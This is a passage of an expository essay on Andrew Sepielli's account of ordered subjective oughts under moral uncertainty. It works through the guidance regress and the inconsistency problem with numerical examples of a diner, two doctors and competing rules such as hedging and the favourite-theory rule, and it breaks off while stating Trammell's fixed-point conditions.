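# Sepielli's hierarchy of subjective oughts under normative uncertainty

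## Moral uncertainty and the two problems of repeated doubt

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or what matters, rather than about ordinary facts. A person can know how a pig lived and died and still not know whether it is wrong to eat it. Moral uncertainty is the main kind of normative uncertainty, a wider term that also includes doubt about what it is rational to do. Philosophers have proposed rules for acting under such uncertainty. But a person can doubt the rule too, and may then want a further rule for acting under that doubt, and so on.

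Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, addressed this difficulty in a 2014 article in *Noûs*, "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You Don't Know ...". He argues that there is an ordered series of oughts, that these can conflict, and that no overall ought resolves the conflict. This account follows his later papers, which restate the view.

### Objective and subjective oughts

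The word "ought" has more than one meaning even when morality is not in doubt. In 2000 the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, passed over the quarterback Tom Brady and drafted Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game for them. Brady became one of the greatest quarterbacks ever. In *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, Sepielli asks whether the 49ers should have drafted Brady. They should have, given how the two careers went, but perhaps not given what anyone could have known on the day. The objective ought concerns what one ought to do given how things are, whatever anyone believes, while the subjective ought concerns what one ought to do given beliefs or probabilities.

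What one subjectively ought to do is not always what is most likely to be objectively right, as a case Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows. A doctor, Jill, can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. A drug's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0, while A has 90. Jill subjectively ought to give A, although she is certain that A is not what she objectively ought to give.

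Jill's uncertainty is about drugs, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, rebuild the case so that all the doubt is moral. A doctor called Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan knows all of this, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or for as much as a human's, and she thinks the two equally likely. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, since it achieves 49 out of a possible 50 if Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing and 98 out of a possible 100 if it counts equally. Yet its expected value is 73.5, against 50 for giving everything to either patient, and it seems the only choice that is not reckless.

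In one sense Susan ought to split the vial, and in another she certainly ought not to. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that these senses must differ. If there were only one, Susan's conclusion that she ought to split the vial would contradict both moral views she takes seriously, and she would have to revise her confidence in them, which she clearly doesn't need to do. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, traces the same thought to a question that people in doubt naturally ask, "What ought I to do when I don't know what I ought to do?" On the most popular reading, the two oughts in that question have different meanings. Moral uncertaintism is the view that in some important sense what one ought to do depends on the probabilities of moral theories. Its critics hold that moral doubt makes no difference to what one ought to do.

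Writers also disagree about whether the relevant probabilities are the credences (degrees of belief) of the agent, the person choosing, or the probabilities that her evidence supports. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, favours what he calls epistemic probabilities, the kind we mention when we express a degree of belief ("there's a slight chance that it will rain") rather than report one ("I have a slight credence in rain"). A person can be wrong about these, so a bigot's confidence does not make his opinions probable. The calculations below use credences for simplicity.

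### Two rules for a morally uncertain diner

The discussion from here on uses one example, with illustrative numbers. An agent has to choose between eating meat and abstaining. She has credence 0.55 in a theory on which eating meat is better than abstaining by 1 unit of moral value, perhaps because it slightly raises the wages of farm workers. She has credence 0.45 in a theory on which abstaining is better by 10 units, because cruelty to animals is as bad as cruelty to people.

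The favourite-theory rule tells her to act on the moral theory she thinks most likely to be true. She should therefore eat the meat. Hedging means giving weight to a less probable theory when more is at stake according to it, and the usual way to hedge is to maximise expected moral value. On that rule she should abstain, and the margin is

0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.95 units.

With stakes of ten to one, she would have to abstain even if her credence in the theory against meat fell to 0.1. The calculation assumes that a unit of value on one theory is the same size as a unit on the other. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden think the problem cannot be solved, while Sepielli and others have tried to solve it.

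Hedging is attractive because people already hedge when they are uncertain about facts. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and a device costing a million dollars that could redirect it. Obviously we should build the device, even though there is a 99.9% chance of wasting the money. If a small probability of disaster can outweigh a near-certain cost, we can ask why a sizeable probability of grave wrongdoing should count for nothing when we decide what to eat for dinner.

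The favourite-theory rule also has a technical weakness, because its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the theory in favour of meat is really two theories, with credences 0.30 and 0.25, which agree about food but differ over punishment. The theory against meat, at 0.45, is now the agent's favourite, so the rule requires her to abstain, though her views about meat have not changed. Hedging still gives 3.95. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the favourite-theory rule in 2014, but Gustafsson recanted in 2022 after finding that, over a series of choices, the rule can recommend a sequence that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent finds credible.

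Besides the difficulty of comparing units, hedging has the problem that a tiny credence in a theory can determine the decision if the stakes on that theory are high enough. For example, a theory with a credence of one in a thousand would outweigh everything else the agent believes about her dinner if slightly more than 999 units were at stake on that theory and 1 unit was at stake on the other side. Many people find that hard to accept. Hedging seems to me the stronger of the two rules, but a reasonable person could doubt it.

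### Blame and guidance

Late-medieval and early modern Catholic theologians, concerned with sin, formulated the first rules of this sort, which they called reflex principles. In 1577, Bartolomé de Medina held that an action is not formally sinful if there is a reasonable probability that it is permitted, a doctrine known as probabilism. In the seventeenth century, the Jansenists wanted people to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more lenient, and some held that one may act if the principle permitting the act is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. This rule would let the agent eat meat, since she assigns a probability of 0.55 to the principle permitting it and 0.45 to the principle forbidding it.

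Philosophers returned to the subject towards the end of the twentieth century, with particular interest in abortion, and gave it sustained attention after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Jacob Ross in 2006 and Sepielli in 2009 followed with papers, and all three defended versions of hedging. Some recent writers share the theologians' interest in blame. Alexander Guerrero argued in 2007, under the slogan "Don't Know, Don't Kill", that a person is blameworthy for killing something that might have moral status. Most recent writers, however, want a guide to action. In a 2014 essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli complained that he could never follow the instruction to do whatever yields the greatest utility, because he is never sure which action that is. A rule for maximising expected utility helps with that, but it does not help someone who doubts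 utilitarianism itself.

The difference in purpose matters once the agent begins to doubt the rule. Someone who wants a rule only for assigning blame can stop at the first one. Whether a killer deserves blame may depend on whether she complied with "Don't Know, Don't Kill", regardless of how confident she was in that principle. Sepielli says only that this is plausible, and it is open to challenge. If doubt about morality bears on blame, doubt about the rule might too. Someone who wants guidance cannot stop at the first rule once she doubts it, because the project's working assumption is that nobody can guide her conduct by a norm about which she is consciously uncertain. That is why the agent needed something beyond her two moral theories, and if she comes to doubt hedging as well, she has to look for a higher rule that she can fully believe.

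### When the agent doubts the rule

Suppose the agent has worked out the 3.95 and is about to abstain when she starts to wonder whether hedging is correct. She decides that the favourite-theory rule is somewhat more likely to be right.

Sepielli's magazine essay includes a story about an adviser that fits his position. You are unsure which view of morality is right, and a philosopher named Tim suggests that you follow rule A. You then become unsure whether to accept A or a competing rule, B, so you return to Tim. He could insist that he has already told you to use A. But if he is willing to dismiss your doubt about A, it is hard to see why he took your doubt about morality seriously. He might as well have told you at the start that morality already settles what to do. More likely, he will offer you a further rule, AA, for people who are unsure between A and B. You can then object that Tim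 has recommended both A and AA, which may conflict.

Suppose A is hedging, B is the favourite-theory rule, and AA is the instruction to act on whichever of those two rules is more probable. Under A, the agent should abstain. Under AA, she should follow B, and so eat the meat. Sepielli thinks Tim faces a problem whether he answers "A", "AA", "both" or "neither". The agent cannot both eat the meat and abstain, and "neither" leaves her without advice. If Tim picks one rule, he needs to give her a reason for rejecting the other.

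The inconsistency problem is that rules at different orders, or stages of doubt, can give different verdicts, so it seems unclear which one the agent ought to follow. The Philosophers' Magazine essay distinguishes this problem from the guidance regress. If nobody can be guided by a rule she doubts, and the agent can doubt AA and every rule above it, then it seems she will never have guidance. At some point she will have to take what Sepielli calls a leap of faith. The rules would then have failed to do what philosophers introduced them to do.

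Either problem can arise without the other. An agent who is quite certain of AA faces no regress, because she has found a rule she can use, but A and AA still conflict over what she should eat for dinner. Conversely, the correct rules at every order might all favour abstaining, and so be consistent, but an agent who doubts every candidate rule would still have no guidance.

Sepielli's hierarchy of oughts is his answer to the inconsistency problem. He answers the guidance regress separately, mainly by arguing that the verdicts of higher and higher rules tend to converge and that a leap taken later is better than one taken sooner. Readers do not always distinguish the two problems. Risberg, for example, describes the distinction between orders of rationality as part of an attempt to solve the regress, whereas Sepielli, in his own essay, describes the *Noûs* article as an attempt to solve the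 inconsistency problem.

Critics often treat both problems as a result of letting moral probabilities into the theory. A theory that allows only rules for factual uncertainty, such as the precautionary rule in the asteroid case, seems to have a principled place to stop. Sepielli replies that it has none, at least for anyone who cares about guidance. A planner who knows the odds and has no moral doubts may still be unsure whether to maximise expected value or follow a more risk-averse rule. She then needs a rule for that doubt. The new rule may conflict with the correct rule for the asteroid, and she can doubt it too. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about rational choice in general. They argue that anyone who believes some choices are rational and others are not has to say what a person should do when she doubts what makes a choice rational.

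## The orders of subjective ought and why none is final

Sepielli thinks the instructions to hedge and to follow the more probable rule don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. He argues that subjective oughts can differ from one another without contradiction, just as Jill's subjective and objective oughts do.

### How the orders differ

Each subjective ought has an order in a series, determined by which probabilities it depends on. In Sepielli's 2017 paper, first-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of the various ways the non-moral world might be and on the reasons for action that the true moral theory gives in each case, whatever the agent thinks of that theory. If the patient's health is what matters, Jill's first-order ought depends on that fact and on the chances that each drug will cure or kill the patient.

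Second-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of moral theories. The third order depends on the probabilities of rules for acting under moral uncertainty, such as hedging and the favourite-theory rule. The series continues in this way, with each order depending on the probabilities of the norms one order below. (In *Subjective and Objective Reasons* Sepielli starts the count one step later, so that doubt about morality belongs to the first order.)

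Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* defines the orders more formally. A norm is sensitive to a belief if a change in that belief alone can make a permissible option impermissible. For n greater than 2, an nth-order norm is sensitive to the agent's non-normative beliefs and to her beliefs about norms of order n − 1, and possibly of lower orders, but not to her beliefs about norms of order n or above. A second-order norm's verdict can change when the agent becomes more confident in utilitarianism, but not when she becomes more confident in hedging.

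Each order also has a correct rule for turning the probabilities into a verdict. The rule is correct whatever the agent thinks of it, so she can be mistaken about what is second-order right given her moral doubts.

### The diner's three verdicts

Suppose that the theory in favour of meat is true and that hedging is the correct second-order rule. But the agent is 0.9 confident in the favourite-theory rule and 0.1 confident in hedging. Her credences in the two moral theories are still 0.55 and 0.45, and she is certain of the facts.

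On the first order she should eat, because eating is in fact better by 1 unit, regardless of her 0.45 credence in the opposing theory. On the second order she should abstain, by the margin of 3.95 units calculated earlier. The theory against meat is false, but only its probability and stakes count here.

The third order takes account of her doubt about hedging. If the correct third-order rule is to act on the more probable second-order rule, she should follow the favourite-theory rule and eat. If the correct third-order rule is itself a form of hedging, we also need to know how much is at stake on each second-order rule. In a similar example Sepielli supposes that the stakes are equal, with each rule assigning 10 to the act it favours and −10 to the other. Eating then has an expected value of

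0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8,

and abstaining has −8. Abstaining would win only if more than nine times as much were at stake according to hedging as according to its rival. With equal stakes, then, she should eat on either third-order rule.

The first-order and third-order verdicts agree only by coincidence. If the theory against meat were true, the first-order verdict would change to abstaining and the other two would not change. If she were 0.9 confident in hedging, only the third-order verdict would change. So it would be a mistake to count two orders against one and conclude that she ought to eat.

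Sepielli holds that nothing is overall the most subjectively right thing for her to do, because the orders are incommensurable, meaning that they do not combine into a single ranking. This is different from a tie. If eating and abstaining were tied on a common scale, a slight improvement in the meal would make eating the better option. Because the orders share no common scale, the same improvement would not make eating the right choice overall.

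### Mary's bad reasoning

An example about belief helps show why Sepielli wants to keep more than one order. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) describes Mary, who trusts a way of reasoning that is in fact bad. Harman does not say what the reasoning is, but the gambler's fallacy would fit. Suppose a coin has landed heads five times in a row, and Mary believes this makes tails more likely on the next toss. She correctly sees that this way of reasoning leads to the conclusion that tails is likely. Harman says that Mary should not believe that conclusion, because her trust in a bad way of reasoning doesn't make it a good one.

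Sepielli agrees that thinking something is true cannot make it true. But he thinks something would go wrong if Mary trusted the reasoning, saw where it led and then refused to draw the conclusion. She would be like a person who decides that an act is right and then fails to do it.

Sepielli therefore holds that Mary's conclusion that tails is likely is not rational relative to her beliefs about the coin, but is rational relative to her belief that those beliefs support it. Relative to both together, he holds that no belief is overall most rational. In his terms, the conclusion is second-order rational but not first-order rational. He can still call Mary's reasoning bad, because good reasoning would have been rational on both orders. Similarly, the diner's confidence in the favourite-theory rule makes it third-order right for her to eat, but it does not make the rule correct, and on the second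 order she still ought to abstain.

Someone who shares Harman's intuition may find this answer too generous to Mary. Many people would simply say that she shouldn't believe that tails is likely. Sepielli can say that the belief fails by one standard, but not that this standard outranks the one by which it succeeds.

According to a University of Toronto notice for one of Sepielli's talks, his framework may also help with problems in epistemology. One such problem concerns higher-order evidence, such as evidence that you have made a mistake in reasoning from your other evidence. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, instead approaches it through the view that, roughly, the standard behind a claim about what someone ought to believe varies with context.

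### Why the orders need no common scale

Distinguishing the orders removes the contradiction, but the diner still has conflicting verdicts about one dinner. It is natural to think that she needs a further ought to choose between them. Sepielli's argument that she does not has four steps:

1. We should treat two standards as commensurable only if we have a practical need to combine them. He takes this from Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics*, where Anderson argues for it about kinds of value.
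2. An agent who is certain of a norm can simply act on it.
3. An agent who is uncertain of a norm cannot be guided by it, and has to go up an order.
4. So the orders never appear to the agent to conflict, even when they do. She has no need to combine them, and they are incommensurable.

Suppose the diner is certain of the theory in favour of meat. She eats, and has no reason to ask about moral uncertainty. If she asks anyway, hedging and the favourite-theory rule give the same answer, since all her credence is in one theory. Now suppose she begins to doubt the theory. Her first-order ought depends on which theory is true, which she does not know, so she needs a second-order rule. If she is sure of hedging, she abstains. If she doubts hedging too, the second-order ought is no more use to her than the first, and only a third-order rule can help. Two orders of ought never guide her at once.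 Sepielli, borrowing a term from Richard Moran, calls each order "transparent" to the ones below it.

Sepielli (2012) supports this in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* by defining what a person subjectively ought to do as her best try at doing what is objectively valuable. He chooses "valuable" over "best" because the best try at doing the best act would be the act most likely to be best, which in Jill's case would mean drug B or C. Value comes in degrees, so a try at doing something valuable can also take account of how bad a failure would be. The definition leaves open how cautious a good try should be, so it does not require anyone to maximise expected value.

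The same idea applies at the higher orders. One ought, in the second-order sense, to make one's best try at doing what one has first-order reason to do, and so on for each order above. A person who wants to make money never has to choose between making money and trying to make it. If she knew how to make it, she would do that. Since she doesn't know, trying is her only way to pursue her aim.

### How well the premises hold up

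It is fairly safe to claim that an agent can act on a norm she is certain of. Weak-willed people fail to act on their certainties, but the argument requires only that they could. A harder case is a person who says she is sure that eating meat is permissible but that she ought to avoid it just in case. Sepielli would have to say that she is either not really sure or incoherent. That is plausible, but it means the argument does not describe people who are incoherent.

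The claim that a norm cannot guide someone who is uncertain about it is more contentious. Sepielli's explanation is that uncertainty inclines the mind toward several acts, none of which makes more sense from the inside than the others. If you have no idea how to answer an exam question, learning that a drug caused your feeling of uncertainty brings you no closer to writing an answer.

This is convincing for someone who has no idea which norm is right, but less so for someone who is 90% sure of one. The norm she favours seems to guide her somewhat, and she seems to feel some pull from its rival, so two orders might seem to compete for her after all. Sepielli could reply that if she weights each norm by its probability, she has already begun to reason at the next order. I think that reply works if she weighs them, but it does not show that someone who simply acts on a norm she is 90% sure of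 has acted without guidance.

Jackson's drug case directly challenges the claim that the orders never appear to conflict, because Jill knows that her subjective and objective oughts disagree. In a similar case that philosophers often discuss, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuer should block neither, despite knowing that this isn't the best option.

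Sepielli discusses the drug case as a conflict between the objective ought and a subjective one, but subjective oughts of different orders can conflict in the same way. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, knows that splitting the vial is not first-order right but concludes that it is second-order right.

Sepielli replies that Jill sees a disagreement but has no practical dilemma. Imagining himself in her place, he asks what to do and gets no answer. He then asks what to do given that this is unclear, concludes that he should prescribe A, and prescribes it. He has no conflict left to resolve, because his conclusion already took into account that A is certainly not the best drug for the patient.

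He compares this with a problem of distribution, following John Broome. We can illustrate the comparison with the values from the drug case by replacing the two possibilities with two people. One policy gives the first person 100 and the second −100, another does the reverse, and a third gives each of them 90. The third policy is nobody's first choice, but it is plainly the fair one. Once we have judged it fair, we don't also have to weigh its fairness against the fact that nobody ranks it first.

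The reply seems right about Jill, and it should work for Susan too, but it weakens the fourth step. The orders can appear to the agent to disagree, though she never faces an open question about which to follow. That is enough for Sepielli's purpose, but it invites another objection. If the higher verdict always settles the matter for her, perhaps the overall ought is just the ought of the highest order she has reached. Sepielli mentions the idea that only the highest-order rules an agent has considered have any force, but does not adopt it. His framework gives him a reason not to, because even if the diner has only the third order to guide her, she still does something second-order wrong if she eats.

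A more serious difficulty comes from comparing two of Sepielli's papers. In the 2017 paper, he writes that an act cannot count as a person's best try unless she is sure that it is. The diner is far from sure that abstaining is the best way to handle her moral doubts, so by that test abstaining is not her best try. It is then unclear in what sense she second-order ought to abstain.

Sepielli's 2012 paper suggests a solution by allowing that we can also judge a try from the outside. In one example, James is playing a carnival game, and the public evidence suggests that he should bounce the ball off the side wall. He believes the ball does not bounce, so he throws it straight at the hole. His throw is a good try given his beliefs, but bouncing the ball would be a good try given the evidence. Abstaining could be the diner's best try in a similar outside sense. If so, however, the lower orders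 matter mainly to people judging her, whereas the argument for incommensurability concerns only her own point of view.

### Advisers and critics

Sepielli calls philosophers who want a single answer about what someone ought to do "Debaters", and those who prefer to distinguish several senses of "ought" "Dividers". Debaters would argue over whether the 49ers should have drafted Tom Brady, while Dividers would accept both answers, each in a different sense. He counts G. E. Moore and Judith Thomson among the Debaters, and Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among the Dividers. Sepielli is a Divider himself, and his hierarchy adds a new division for every order of doubt. Some recent Debaters propose a "deliberative" ought to settle conflicts between the objective and subjective ones, but if Sepielli's argument succeeds, the agent has no use for it.

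Sepielli compares disputes about overall rightness with a dispute over whether a vodka martini is really a martini. We could change the meaning of "martini" and lose nothing. A Debater can object that the meaning of "right" matters a great deal, since people would die if we redefined it to include killing for thrills. The Divider answers that the choice between an objective and a subjective meaning of overall rightness has no such effect, because people would still follow objective norms when certain and subjective norms when uncertain.

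Sepielli grants that the Debater has a good reply, which is that we also use these judgments when we are not deciding how to act ourselves. If I think that what I did last year was wrong, I may apologise. If I think you are wrong to use force against someone, I may try to stop you. I can think that your beliefs, or the ones I held last year, differ from the facts, but I can't think this of my present beliefs.

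Sepielli does not apply this to the diner, but we can extend her case to include an adviser who knows the whole set-up. If he told her that the theory in favour of meat is true, she would eat it. If he convinced her that hedging is correct, she would abstain. If he helped her act on her own view of the rules, she would eat it. The adviser has to choose between the orders, which the diner never has to do.

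A Divider can reply that what an adviser ought to say depends on his own oughts, so he doesn't first need an overall verdict about the person he is advising. This reply also helps with the case of Tim, who recommended a rule and then a further rule for people who doubted it. A listener who believes him about the first rule can act on it and doesn't need the second, while one who still doubts the first can use only the second. Tim can therefore recommend both without leaving his listener to choose between them.

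Critics are in a different position, because they judge the act afterwards. If the diner abstains, one critic can say that she passed up the better option, another that she handled her moral doubts well, and a third that she acted against her own view of the rules. All three can be right. A Debater will say that whether she owes the farm workers an apology for their slightly lower wages depends on whether she acted wrongly, full stop. The Divider will say that we should ask directly when apologies are due, and that apologies and blame may depend on different orders of ought. Sepielli leaves this to normative ethics.

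I find the Divider's answer plausible, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Anderson's principle concerns practical need in general, but the other steps show only that the agent has no such need while deciding. To conclude that the orders are incommensurable, Sepielli also has to show that critics, and people looking back on their own acts, can do without a common scale. He would need to examine apology, blame and intervention in some detail.

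A Debater can also reject Anderson's principle. Sepielli notes Ted Sider's view that only some concepts capture the fundamental structure of the world. If overall rightness were one of them, there could be a fact about what the diner ought to do overall even if nobody ever needed to know it. Tarsney considers the possibility that the orders conflict and no all-things-considered norm resolves them. He does not find it particularly promising, though he does not argue against it. He adds that one could read Sepielli as accepting a single overall standard of rationality, which people in doubt at every order could not fully satisfy. The 2017 paper counts against that reading, since Sepielli says there that an ought relative to all the probabilities does not seem to be of much theoretical use.

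## Whether an agent in doubt at every order can still be guided

The hierarchy includes a correct rule for every order of doubt, but a rule can guide the diner only if she believes it. If she doubts hedging, and also doubts every rule for handling that doubt, knowing that each order has some correct rule does not help her.

### The guidance regress

Sepielli sets out the regress with three groups of norms. The T norms are ordinary moral theories, the U norms are rules for acting under uncertainty about those theories, and the V norms are rules for acting under uncertainty about the U norms. The argument is:

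1. A norm cannot guide an agent who is consciously uncertain about it.
2. So an agent who is uncertain among the T norms needs a U norm, one who is uncertain among the U norms needs a V norm, and so on.
3. An agent can be uncertain at every order.
4. So there can be an agent whom no norm can guide.

The third premise is hard to deny. Sepielli suspects that uncertainty at every order is typical, since people who are unsure about morality are unlikely to be sure of a thousandth-order rule. He argued for subjective oughts on the grounds that people need them to guide their actions when they are unsure what they objectively ought to do, and the conclusion threatens that argument. If the diner ends up without guidance anyway, she seems no better off than if she had stopped at her two moral theories.

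The series of oughts removes the contradiction between rules of different orders, but it does not stop the regress, because each new order adds another rule that the diner can doubt.

One could reject the first premise and say that a rule can guide the diner if she is 90% sure of it. The regress would then often end early. But Sepielli's case against an overall ought depends on the same premise.

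### Doubts that never come to mind

The first answer, in the essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, starts from the fact that people do manage to act. Although Sepielli works on uncertainty, he cannot recall the regress ever forcing him into a leap of faith. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Dispositional uncertainty is the attitude he has towards any claim he wouldn't bet his life on, whether or not he is thinking about it. Conscious uncertainty involves feeling directionless while deliberating. He is only dispositionally uncertain about what the strings on a guitar are, but he is also consciously uncertain about those on a banjo. He can therefore simply play an A7 chord on a guitar, but can only try to play one on a banjo.

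In his 2012 paper, Sepielli describes two ways a doubt can stay out of consciousness. Someone turning a doorknob usually takes for granted that it will stay on the door. Someone going over her plans for the day may feel certain that the bus will leave at 6:55, although she would not stake her life on it. Neither person needs a rule for acting under uncertainty.

Only conscious doubt prevents a norm from guiding an agent. Suppose the diner wonders whether eating meat is wrong, then wonders how to handle that doubt, and settles on hedging without questioning that choice. She would admit, if pressed, that hedging might be wrong, but she isn't thinking about that, so hedging can guide her. Sepielli remarks that nobody seems to be stuck waiting for certainty about what she ought to do at the 242nd order.

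One could object that this makes guidance depend on an accident of human psychology. Sepielli replies that the order at which conscious doubt ends may be an accident, but that doubt must end at some order. The second claim is plausible for any finite mind.

He raises a more serious objection himself. Suppose a doctor is consciously unsure whether your child may take a certain medicine. In one version, she prescribes it despite her doubts. In the other, she prescribes it after a large gulp of coffee, or "Eye of the Tiger" on the hospital radio, gives her a rush of confidence. The second version should not comfort you any more than the first, because the doctor is reckless with your child's health in both. The same is true of the diner if her doubts about hedging fade only because she is hungry.

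Sepielli concludes that the fading of conscious doubt solves the psychological problem of how people can act without leaping, but not the normative problem of how they can avoid recklessness about moral risks. This also matters for the hierarchy, because if acting with guidance is no better than leaping, it is hard to see why our need for subjective oughts to guide action should count in their favour.

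Tarsney adds that, on this view, practical agents never fully satisfy the demands of rationality. He finds this plausible for people, who have limited time and attention, but much less plausible for an agent who can carry out any reasoning instantly and has perfect access to her own beliefs. Such an agent could not rely on overlooking her doubts, and it would be strange if she could never make a fully rational choice.

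### Why a later leap may be better

Sepielli's fallback position is that higher-order rules postpone recklessness but don't eliminate it. He thinks it is better to act without guidance when in doubt about the rules for moral uncertainty than when in doubt about morality itself, and better still to do so when the doubt is one order higher.

Sepielli thinks it more plausible that a person who leaps implicitly accepts some reasonable rule, without considering the alternatives, than that she acts completely arbitrarily. For example, a diner who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong might do whatever seems most likely to be right, without noticing that this is itself a rule for handling uncertainty. If leaps were completely arbitrary, the doctor might just as well give your child turpentine or go porcupine-hunting. Going up an order would not help either, since she might then leap to an absurd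 rule, such as minimising expected moral value.

Suppose she does this with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 in her two moral theories. She eats. If she had considered hedging, she might have found it much more convincing than the rule she was following. She could still doubt both rules and have to leap at the next order, but she would be acting on some way of combining their verdicts. By her own standards, this is better than following one rule as though the other had no chance of being correct.

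Sepielli also thinks that the agent should examine the rules before combining them. He treats moral reasoning as a way of gathering evidence, and cites a 1967 paper by I. J. Good showing that gathering more evidence almost always has some value from the agent's own perspective. He is less sure how to show that becoming aware of the alternatives in the first place is rational, but he says the question is moot for his readers because they already know about the alternatives.

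The argument for combining the rules is stronger than the appeal to Good's result, which assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and loses nothing by gathering the evidence. The diner may be unsure whether to maximise expected value, and her dinner gets cold while she reflects. Someone with her doubts would need a reason to reflect further that did not presuppose the kind of rule she doubts.

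It is also unclear when she should stop. If a leap is always better one order higher, whichever leap she takes, she could have taken a better one. Sepielli claims only that the later leap is better in a certain sense, other things being equal, and he describes this reply as at an early stage of development. The lack of a stopping point would matter less if going higher eventually made no difference to what she should do.

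### Agreement about the act

Sepielli's second answer is that the diner may become certain about what to do without becoming certain of any rule. We can apply his example to her dinner. She is slightly more confident in T1, which favours eating, than in T2, which favours abstaining, but more is at stake according to T2. U1 is the favourite-theory rule, so it favours eating, while U2 is hedging and favours abstaining. This time she is far more confident in hedging, as Sepielli says he is, and we can set her credence in it at 0.9.

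She is also unsure how to handle her doubt about U1 and U2. One third-order rule, V1, is to act on whichever is more probable. That is U2, so under V1 she should abstain. Another, V2, is to hedge between U1 and U2. The stakes are equal, as before, with U1 and U2 each giving 10 to the act it favours and −10 to the other. Her credences in U1 and U2 are now reversed, so the scores are too, and under V2 abstaining scores 8 and eating −8. She should abstain under both V1 and V2, so she does not have to decide between them.

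This is consistent with the claim that only a norm she is certain of can guide her. Tarsney points out that a disjunction of norms, such as "either V1 or V2 is correct", is itself a norm if it implies a verdict about some act. The diner can be certain of the disjunction while doubting each part. Going up another order should not change the verdict, since a higher-order rule would be perverse if it recommended eating when every rule she takes seriously at the order below recommends abstaining.

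But agreement depends on the numbers. Suppose her credence in hedging is 0.8 and her credence in the favourite-theory rule is 0.2, and that the favourite-theory rule gives eating 100 and abstaining −100. The values according to hedging are still 10 and −10. Third-order hedging now gives eating

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−10) = 12,

and gives abstaining −12. On V2 she should eat, but on V1 she should still abstain, because hedging remains the likelier second-order rule.

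Going up to the fourth order may or may not help. Suppose she is again 0.8 confident in hedging and 0.2 confident in following the likelier rule. If V1 uses the values of 10 and −10 from the rule it selects, fourth-order hedging gives eating 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. Following the likelier third-order rule also means eating, so the two agree. But if V1 gives abstaining 100 and eating −100, fourth-order hedging gives eating 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.4, so she should abstain if she hedges but eat if she follows the likelier rule. If her credences stay the same and following the likelier rule always carries stakes of 100, the two rules will disagree at every order, each alternating between eating and abstaining.

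Sepielli thinks there are good reasons to treat the stakes on U1 and U2 as roughly equal, but he does not give them in the 2017 paper. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, so it requires comparing stakes between rules for uncertainty as well as between moral theories.

Sepielli acknowledges that agreement is harder to reach if we divide acts and rules more finely. There are many ways of eating meat, and many kinds of hedging, which differ in how strongly they avoid risk. He replies that people tend not to make such fine distinctions when consciously deliberating. They think in terms of "eat meat" and "don't eat meat", and he himself mostly distinguishes hedging from doing what is most probably best.

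That is a fair description of how people think, but it raises the same problem as the doctor case. If the diner reaches agreement only because she has not thought about more cautious forms of hedging, the agreement may be no more reassuring than a gulp of coffee. It is more reassuring if it remains after she considers them.

### Ruling out some acts

Even when the rules recommend different acts, they may all rank certain acts below others. Sepielli therefore says that calling an act guided or unguided is a simplification, because an act can be guided relative to one alternative but not another. The doctor may have doubts about the medicine, but she is certain that she should not give your child turpentine, so prescribing the medicine is guided relative to giving turpentine.

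The case of Susan the doctor shows how this can be useful. She has one vial, which she can give entirely to Anne, a human, or to Charlotte, a chimpanzee, or split between them. Suppose she is unsure whether to maximise expected value or to choose the act whose worst possible value is highest.

| Susan's choice | Expected value | Worst possible value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything to Anne | 50 | 50 |
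| Everything to Charlotte | 50 | 0 |
| Split the vial | 73.5 | 49 |

Splitting the vial has the highest expected value, while giving it all to Anne has the highest worst-case value. Splitting is better than giving it all to Charlotte on both measures, so Susan can rule out giving it all to Charlotte. She still can't settle whether to split the vial or give it all to Anne, because the two measures rank those options differently.

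Partial guidance is less helpful to the diner, because she has only two options and her rules disagree about which is better. She may already be certain that she should not steal her neighbour's dinner, but that does not help her choose between the two. Sepielli concedes that an agent in doubt at every order may sometimes have to take an unguided leap, but he denies that this makes the higher rules useless.

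### Trammell's fixed-point theorem

Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) discusses convergence as a "fixed point" solution to the regress. A fixed point is a result that stays the same however many more orders of uncertainty the agent considers. Philip Trammell later proved that, under certain conditions, every act has a fixed point, so the agent ends up with a definite value for each act even though she is never certain of a rule.

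As Tarsney states the conditions, the agent must give positive credence to only finitely many norms at each order. The norms must be complete, covering every option, and cardinal, giving each option a numerical value on a shared scale. They must also be "compromising", meaning that a higher-order norm gives an act a value strictly between the lowest and highest values the act has one order below, unless those are equal.

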